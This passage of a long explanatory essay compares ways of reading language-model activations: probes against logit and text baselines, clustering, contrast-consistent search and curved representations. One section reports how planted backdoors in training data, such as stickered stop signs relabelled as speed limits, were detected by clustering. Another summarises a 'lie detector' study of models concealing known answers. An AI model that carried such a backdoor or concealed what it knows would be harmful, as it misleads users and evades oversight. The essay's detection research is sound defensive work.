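| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

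The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because in 113 of the 1,200 trials the reply contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared at this size, and the confidence interval for that advantage barely excludes zero.

The bias also depends on the prompt's wording. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. A model that fails under one wording may therefore compute the answer about as well as it does under a wording where it succeeds.

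Part of the probe's success has little to do with logic, because some false conclusions are implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In those cases, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

Both the margin and the probe reading are measured after the question, so the experiment doesn't show what the state would have been if nobody had asked.

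### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to distinguish three possible causes. If the margin has a high AUC, the model is miscalibrated, and a better threshold fixes the answers.

If the probe does well but the margin's AUC is close to 0.5, the information is concealed. Suppose activations have two entries and u is (1, 0), so the margin is the first entry. The true statements have activations (5, 1) and (3, 2), and the false ones have (5, −1) and (3, −2). Both groups have margins of 5 and 3, so no threshold on the margin can separate them, but a probe that uses the second entry makes no errors.

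If both the probe and the margin do badly, Villuri and colleagues classify the information as absent. "Absent" here means only that their linear probes could not find it, since a powerful enough probe could always compute the answer from the premises.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a smaller concealed part. One result with the 4B model fits none of the three cases. When the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUC was 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin ranked almost every pair backwards, so it held the information, but with the sign reversed.

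A second task removed clues from the wording. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe that used only the candidate did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the absent case. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704.

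Villuri and colleagues call the concealed part real but thin, which fairly describes the logic results. On the short paths, though, the probe's advantage was about 0.12, larger than anywhere in the logic task. So the task that best controlled for surface clues showed the largest concealed share, although the model did poorly on it and even the probe made many errors.

A model may also withhold an answer because of its instructions or training. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, showed such models the right answer among plausible decoys and used their internal states to identify which candidate they recognised. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 under every form of concealment tested. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a model, it fell to the level found for questions the model had never been able to answer. This is good evidence that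 activations can be used to distinguish withholding from ignorance, but it does not settle whether the answer is also missing from the token probabilities.

### Facts that the model ranks correctly but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a much larger gap than the one in the logic task. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Another model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. For each question, the researchers measured knowledge as

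K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

where a pair counts as correctly ranked if the correct answer has the higher score. They took some scores from the output, using the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for its length, or the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer.

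One question for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. K was 0.625 for the best output score and 1 for the probe, a relative gap of 60%.

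The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. The average across the three models was 40%. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. The probe could not have ranked these answers highest just because the model was likely to generate them, since none of them appeared in the samples. The training and test questions also shared no subjects or answers, so the probe could not have learned the facts from its training data.

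### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap for facts, because K depends only on the order of answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change that order. The use of relative figures doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. In relative terms, the probe's advantage in the logic task was about 9% at 0.6B and less than 1% at 8B.

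The tasks differ, however, because the premises of a logical argument are in the prompt, while the model has to retrieve an obscure book's author from its weights. A model might represent an answer well enough to recognise it without being able to retrieve it. The evaluations also differ, since Villuri and colleagues compared trials across many arguments and Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to one question at a time.

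The output baselines also differ. In the study of facts, the closest measure to the logit margin is the probability of "True", which was the best output score in every setting. This probability also depends on how much probability the model gives to tokens other than "True" and "False", so the margin between those two might rank the answers differently. Computing that margin for the same answer pairs would show whether some of the 40% is already in the output.

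The results are compatible. The logic study shows that a bad threshold can cause most of a large gap between a probe and the model's answers. The study of facts found a gap that no threshold could produce, but the size of that gap varies greatly between models.

A model may also be able to express a fact that it fails to give immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models reason before answering, the failure rate falls to 11% or 12%. Researchers can therefore elicit many of the facts missing from a first answer without access to the model's activations.

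### What the token probabilities already contain

A large gain from reading activations may only mean the output baseline was weak. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to find a direction, the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, and then chose answers by their score along it. This beat choosing by the log-probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on two factual benchmarks, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

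The log-probability of an answer's text also depends on how common its wording is, so it is a weak measure of what the model can work out. A stronger output baseline would list the candidates as lettered options and compare the letters' probabilities. Gains over the log-probability of the text alone don't show that the information was missing from the output.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's activations often estimated economic statistics better than its written answers did. This doesn't establish that the activations contained more than the token probabilities either, because a written answer is produced from those probabilities and can leave out information they contain.

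Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is output confidence. The probes predicted a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the highest token probability and the length of the activation vector. Over 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal. The remaining signal varied by model, and was clear in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but not in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

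A stronger baseline combines everything available without activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained one on the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, then measured how much adding the activations improved it. When models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, the AUC rose by only about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because the identifiers alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the activations raised the AUC for Llama by 0.039, with a confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052. The activations did add information, but the size of the gain can't be inferred from the AUC of a probe trained on the activations alone.

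Even a single measure of confidence can match a probe. For the code model DiffuCoder, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 for a correctness probe and 0.838 for token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUC was 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for the log-probability of the code.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, predicted whether changing an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. Their probe, which read the model's activations, scored 0.760, compared with 0.651 for predictions from the words of the prompt. A classifier trained on token entropy scored 0.727, and the difference between it and the probe was not statistically significant.

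### What another reader could work out

A question's subject and difficulty can be strong predictors of whether a model will answer it correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four baselines based on the question's wording, its subject, its expected difficulty, and simple measures such as its length. For Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 factual questions, reading the activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the improvement was 21 to 25 points.

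Kazei's probes also distinguished questions that a model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly. They beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. This is evidence that the activations hold information beyond the prompt features, but no baseline used the logits. The probes read activations just before the first word of the reply, and refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so the first token's probabilities might predict a refusal about as well as the probes do.

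Once a model has written some of its reasoning, a reader has more evidence about whether its answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe used the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

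On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about each question did about as well as the probe. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than difficulty. However, a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text did about as well. Much of the information was therefore in the visible reasoning, although token confidence did not capture it.

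In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. For example, they predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly, using either Llama's activations or those of Gemma or Qwen on the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

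This could be because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on mathematics, so signs that Gemma will succeed also help to predict whether Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain was about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

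This selection favours a model's own activations. When Gemma's activations correctly predict whether Gemma will succeed on a selected question, they give the wrong prediction for the other model. The factual result is still evidence of model-specific information, because two sets of activations with the same information would do equally well. But the 5% figure does not measure the advantage on ordinary questions.

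A model's activations can also hold information that is missing from its answers but is not specific to that model. Qwen's answers left out its verdict on whether a logical conclusion follows, but this is a fact about the text, so the same verdict could be read from another model. When Villuri and colleagues read Phi-3.5-mini's activations on the same trials, the AUC was 0.990.

Even information specific to the model may not show whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a wrong answer comes from a misleading association the model learned, the activations look much like those behind a correct answer. Errors that don't come from such an association are easier to detect. A correctness probe could therefore beat every baseline on average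 and still miss many errors caused by misleading associations.

### Which baselines should a probe beat?

The right baseline for a probe depends on the claim. A model may answer wrongly only because the threshold for choosing between answers is badly set. To show that its activations hold information missing from its output, a probe has to beat the logit margin with a threshold fitted on separate examples. Researchers should also try giving the model a few worked examples and room to reason, because either may bring the information into the answer.

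A probe shows that activations hold information missing from the output only if it outperforms a predictor trained on the model's token probabilities, with the same labelled examples and as much tuning. Outperforming the single word the model printed is not enough. For factual questions, the predictor should also use repeated samples and the model's judgement of each candidate answer.

A claim that activations reveal more than the text should be tested against a baseline that uses the prompt, the question's difficulty and everything the model has written so far. Villuri and colleagues found that this baseline matters when models write their own conclusions instead of answering YES or NO. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the activations.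 A good text baseline may also need a second language model, as in Kirin's study. A comparison with other models' activations is necessary only if the claim is that the information is specific to one model. Selectivity can't replace any of these baselines, because it measures how well a probe can memorise random labels.

The most useful figure is the improvement from adding activations to the baseline, measured on the same test examples and reported with a confidence interval. Small improvements need care because, as Kazei notes, choosing the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines gives the probe a slight advantage even when the activations add nothing.

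These comparisons are harder for a state such as gloom. A researcher could ask the model for a sadness rating and use the probabilities of all ten digits, as Martorell and Bianchi did in March, but the question would change the state. Without a question, the available output is the reply and the probabilities of its tokens. A gloom probe should at least predict some of the model's later behaviour, such as which tasks it chooses, better than a second language model given the same conversation and those probabilities.

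## What can clustering find without labels?

Clustering could find a state that nobody had thought to look for, because it doesn't need labeled examples. To train a probe for gloom, someone first has to decide which example replies are gloomy. A clustering algorithm receives only the activations and groups those that lie close together. The researcher then has to work out what, if anything, the members of each group have in common.

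### From activations to clusters

Suppose a researcher has recorded 10,000 replies from a chat model and wants to know what kinds of state they fall into. The researcher takes one activation per reply at a chosen layer, perhaps averaged over the reply's tokens, and normalises it by subtracting the overall average and rescaling, because otherwise a few entries with very large values could dominate every distance between activations. The researcher then reduces the number of dimensions, because distances separate near points from far ones less well in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping only the directions along which the activations vary most.

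The most familiar grouping algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm tries to minimise

J = Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} |hᵢ − μₖ|²

where hᵢ is an activation and μₖ is the average of the activations in cluster k. The algorithm starts from K provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

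The silhouette score is a common way to judge the fit. For one activation, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means that the activation lies well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means that it lies on a border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. The average over all activations is the score for the whole clustering.

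Neither number shows that the data contain groups. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 8 are evenly spaced, but with K = 2 the best split puts 1 to 4 in one cluster and 5 to 8 in the other. J falls from 42 for a single cluster to 10 for two, and it would fall to 2 for four clusters and 0 for eight. The average silhouette for the two clusters is 0.54. K-means returns K clusters because the researcher asked for K, and it would also divide a mood that varies smoothly from sad to happy into K clusters.

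### Poisoned training data

Activation clustering began as a security tool. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used it to look for training examples that an attacker had planted. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

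A network that has learned this gives a real speed limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label for different reasons, and Chen and colleagues expected the difference to show in the activations. They trained a network on the suspect data, collected activations from its last hidden layer and handled each class separately. They reduced the activations to ten dimensions with a relative of PCA and split them in two with k-means. When 10% of the images in each class of handwritten digits were doctored, the split separated them from the real ones with almost 100% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so most of the separation came from the network's processing. (With a third of each class doctored, the pixels alone reached 90.8%.)

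K-means also splits clean classes in two, so a second test is needed to tell whether a split indicates poisoning. In Chen and colleagues' data, clean classes had silhouette scores of at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, which suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. But two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. A more reliable test was to remove one cluster, retrain the network and see how it classified the removed examples. The retrained network mostly assigned real examples to their labeled class and doctored examples to their original class.

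The silhouette test did much worse in a later comparison. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) tried it on 18 attacks that added barely visible patterns to small colour photographs. With a wide network, the test missed 11 of them, even though the researchers had set the threshold at 0.52 to give it its best results without false alarms.

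The splits were often good. When Xiang and colleagues supplied the attacked class, k-means put 79% to 99% of the doctored images in the smaller cluster, and in 14 of the 18 cases that cluster contained almost no clean images. The silhouette score had failed to distinguish these real splits from arbitrary ones. With a narrower network, the best threshold was 0.29 and many splits were poor. In one attack, the smaller cluster held 23% of the doctored images and 42% of the clean ones. A silhouette threshold from one network is therefore of little use in setting the threshold for another.

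### Twelve clusters in a model's reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clustering to study how a language model's activations changed as it settled on a move. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in text before each move.

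They averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence of reasoning and sampled 25,000 of the 153,622 sentences. PCA reduced each average from 2,880 numbers to 100, which kept 78% of the variance. They then scaled the resulting vectors to equal length and ran k-means with K = 12. They used labels only after clustering, when they compared the clusters with each sentence's labelled role in the reasoning, such as reading the grid or working out a route.

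The clusters matched the sentence types only weakly, with a normalised mutual information of 0.131 on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Some of the shortfall comes from the comparison itself, since twelve equal clusters that perfectly subdivided four equally common sentence types would score only about 0.7. The labels, which the same model wrote, are also imperfect. Only 32% of the sentences it had marked as checking its own work belonged in that category when compared with human labels. Still, 0.131 is too low to treat the clusters as sentence types, and Okcu and colleagues refer to them by number.

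HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and can leave others out, classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. K-means had to assign each of those sentences to a cluster, so cluster membership may mean very little for most of them.

However, the clusters are somewhat related to the model's decisions. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers made the model choose a move immediately and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at the point where the preferred move stopped changing, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same decisions. It was also about 1.6 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, for better or worse. K-means used no information about moves, so this is reasonable evidence that cluster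 10 is related to deciding. But sentences that reconsider a move probably also share wording, so clusters based on the words alone might show the same pattern.

### What the probes and edits added

Before gpt-oss-20b reasoned, one probe could tell whether it held the key with 100% accuracy on unseen states, and another found its exact location 34.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. After reasoning, these figures fell to 89.5% and 13.1%, but the moves fitted the decoded state better. The study measures this fit with the belief-action gap, which is the expected value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best one, given the state the probes decode. On unseen states, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. The size of this change is uncertain because the calculation relies on a model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences that predicted only 29% of its unseen moves before reasoning and 45%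 after.

In three cases gpt-oss-20b moved into a wall even though it had correctly answered in a separate run that the way was blocked. When asked about neighbouring walls in a set of 15 states, the model was always right, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. But the model could have worked out each answer from the grid in the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had used the information when it moved.

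A nonlinear probe on the last twelve tokens of unfinished reasoning predicted how settled the choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used the reasoning's length. The researchers also tried to change the decisions. Steering those tokens along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all twelve activations with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence of text that recommended the second-favourite move had far more influence. It changed the choice in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

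Here too, decodable information gave little control over behaviour. But the probe read how settled the model's choice of move was, while the edits tried to change which move it chose, so the two results are less comparable than they seem. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the edits may have failed for technical reasons.

### Looking for truth with no answer key

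Contrast-consistent search also works without labels, but it uses logic instead of distance. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and exactly one of the two is true. They recorded an activation for each text, then subtracted the average of all "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations and the average of all "No" texts from the "No" activations, so that the word itself would not separate them. A linear probe then gave the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimised the average over all questions of

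L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers reached 67.2% with the threshold set to split them evenly, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, placing wrong answers earlier in the prompt reduced the accuracy of the output from 80.4% to 70.9%, but contrast-consistent search still reached 83.8%. This suggested that the method could recover correct answers from a model's internal states even when its output was wrong, although the wrong answers in the prompt did not mislead most of the other models.

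The method divides the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the results with each group treated as true and reported the higher score, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also outlined a way to identify the true group using logic.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h always gives one text a probability of 1 and the other 0. Both terms of the loss are then zero, the best possible value, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

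The proof shows that such probes exist, but training a linear probe might never produce one in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. K-means and PCA separated the prompts by the added word rather than by sentiment, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many runs of contrast-consistent search did the same, and whether a run did so depended only on the probe's random starting values.

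The methods made a similar mistake with a more natural distraction. When the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, they predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt included only the information that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted Alice's answer, while k-means and PCA mostly predicted the right one.

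*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalising by subtracting the averages removes the largest difference within each pair, between "Yes" and "No", but the next largest need not be knowledge. The problem persisted in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), where most methods still found the most prominent feature, such as political leaning or toxicity, even when the prompt asked about something else. Clustering 10,000 chat replies would probably run into the same problem. Subject, length and language are likely to separate replies far more than mood does, so the tomato reply might be grouped with other gardening advice.

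### Thousands of local regions

Using many more clusters might leave room for the less prominent differences. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. An activation in that region is approximately

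h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where z is a list of ten numbers that gives the activation's position within the region. K-means supplies the starting centres. Training then adjusts the centres and directions together so that 100 million activations from ordinary text become as probable as possible under the model.

One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction, and its directions separate fantasy from sitcoms and spy stories. Another covers little more than the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and committees. Several neighbouring regions cover emotions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. Llama's regions mostly follow themes, whereas Gemma's tend to follow particular words, so the same method can produce different groupings in two models.

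Interventions provide some evidence that these regions are meaningful. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually shifted the text towards the region's theme more effectively than steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, though writing the theme in the prompt worked better still. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Shafran and colleagues also tested whether they could isolate and change particular facts. When the fact was a place's continent, the regions scored 85.7% in Gemma, compared with 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder, and the centres alone were enough. When it was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres cut the score from 80% to 39%, so the local directions were needed too. Choosing the relevant centres and directions for these tests required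 labelled examples.

Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve steering. The figure of 32,000 is best understood as a choice of resolution rather than a count of the states Llama can be in.

### Where language comes back in

K-means works on numbers alone, and nobody asks the model anything, but people choose the inputs that produce the numbers. Chen and colleagues used class labels to decide which images to compare. The sentences in the grid study all came from one game, and punctuation determined where each one ended. Contrast-consistent search needs a question with two opposite answers, which already specifies most of what the search is meant to find. If none of the inputs puts the model in a certain state, no cluster can correspond to that state.

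Naming the clusters brings language back in. For each region they examined, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 25 texts that fitted it well and asked for the theme. The model could answer that there was no pattern, but neither it nor the human annotators did so often. Perhaps nearly all the regions have a theme, or perhaps people and language models can find one in almost any 25 similar texts. Mixing in sets of randomly chosen texts would show how often they find a pattern where there is none.

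A plausible name can also be wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests names for single features, mostly from sparse autoencoders. It writes texts that should activate the feature if the name is right and similar texts that shouldn't, then revises the name based on the results. One feature was first named for technology and troubleshooting but turned out to respond to informal French. For another, the names "coding snippets and equations" and "medical research" fit about equally well.

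A revised name beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which model wrote the revisions. This is weaker evidence for revising than it seems, because the original competed against up to four revisions. If all five names were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. The French example shows the danger of a quick label more clearly than these percentages.

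People usually name a cluster by reading the replies in it rather than the activations. The name "gloomy" may therefore describe only the mood of the text and not the model's internal state. Probes trained on acted moods have the same problem, which clustering was supposed to avoid.

### Testing a cluster

K-means produces clusters from any data, so a cluster is only a hypothesis until it passes some checks. The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with other random seeds, samples and algorithms. Groups that disappear are poor candidates for states of the model. Groups that persist may still be arbitrary. For example, the numbers 1 to 8 are evenly spaced, but the best division into two clusters is always 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. Persistent groups may also reflect an irrelevant difference between prompts, such as whether they contain the word "Banana" or "Shed".

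Clustering, like probing, needs a baseline computed from the input alone. Chen and colleagues used pixels as their baseline, and the equivalent for text is to cluster the input embeddings. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), classifiers that used only the text sorted requests with 83% to 86% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for probes on Llama's activations.

A cluster, like a gloom probe, should predict later behaviour better than the text does. To test this, a researcher could fix the cluster centres using one set of conversations, then assign new conversations to the nearest centre. The researcher could also compare the clusters with random groups of the same sizes.

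In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) clustered examples by attribution scores instead of activations. These scores estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to an answer. For each cluster, they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of connections that can largely reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest are disabled. They then tested the circuit on new examples. When they mixed examples of two tasks for GPT-2, each of the seven clusters contained examples of only one task. The circuits worked well on their own task and hardly at all on the other, whereas circuits from randomly grouped examples worked on both.

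Differences within a single task were harder to find. Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs of task variants for which there was already good evidence of different mechanisms. Circuits from the clusters clearly separated the variants in four pairs, but circuits from random groups also showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. A cluster of gloomy replies would need a similar test. Researchers would move activations from other replies towards the cluster's centre, then compare the effect on the model's later choices with the effect of an equally large move in a random direction.

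## What does the shape of activations add?

K-means divides a smooth range of moods into separate groups, and a probe reduces it to a score along one direction. Some properties suit neither method. The days of the week, for example, are naturally arranged in a loop, because Sunday leads back to Monday. Interpretability researchers call a curve or surface on which activations lie a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, acknowledge that the term is partly aspirational, because whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition is still an open problem.

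### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the activations for the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives both days the same score, 0.62, but one that also reads the second can distinguish them.

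The second coordinate alone gives all seven days different scores, but it misrepresents which days are close together. Monday scores 0, Thursday 0.43 and Friday −0.43, so the two days closest to Monday by score are the two farthest from it on the circle.

Averaging causes a different problem when activations lie on a curve, because the average can fall off the curve. If the twelve months lie on a circle, January might be at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). Their average is the centre, (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. Steering halfway from January to July in a straight line leads to the centre, while following the circle halfway to July leads to April or October. A difference-of-means direction can also fail completely. If one group of prompts is split evenly between January and July and another between April and October, both groups average to the centre, so the difference is zero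 even though the groups don't overlap.

### Fitting a curve

Researchers usually look for such a shape in a real model by choosing a variable, averaging the activations for each of its values, reducing the number of dimensions with PCA and drawing a smooth curve through the averages. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" It reduced the activations from layer 28 to 64 dimensions, then averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, so two days after Monday and three days after Sunday both counted towards Wednesday. Days and months formed loops, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

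Fitting a curve to the activations for the seven days of the week is weak evidence on its own, because a flexible curve can pass through any seven points in any order. A researcher should fit the curve on some of the prompts, then check whether the nearest point on it to each new activation gives the right day. The distance between the new activations and the curve also matters. A harder test leaves out one day, such as Wednesday, and predicts its position from the other six.

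### How many dimensions does a shape have?

A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.

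Imagine a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. If the points are evenly dense in that area, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball. A ball with half the radius contains half of the available space on a line, a quarter on a flat surface and 1/2ᵈ in d dimensions. The chance that r₂ is more than twice r₁ is therefore 1/2ᵈ, so the ratio tends to be closer to 1 when the dimension is higher. For N points, this gives the estimate

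d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

If four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 3.2, the logarithms add up to 1.99, and d is 4/1.99, or about 2. Real estimates need far more points. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using this formula, and they discard the largest 10%. For 2,500 points on a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, they estimated d at 2.01.

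The estimated dimension can depend on how many points are sampled. Facco and colleagues took points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. They estimated a dimension of 2 from about 1,000 points, but got higher values from larger samples. With more points, the nearest neighbours are so close that the noise accounts for much of the distance between them.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied the formula to six small models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 entries. The estimated dimension rose to between 19 and 22 in the middle layers and then fell. Each estimate used only about 1,800 activations per layer, so larger samples might change it. The estimates also don't show what any of the 20 or so dimensions represent.

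### How a model counts the characters in a line

We know much more about how one curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku works. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. The model has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens don't come with character counts. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

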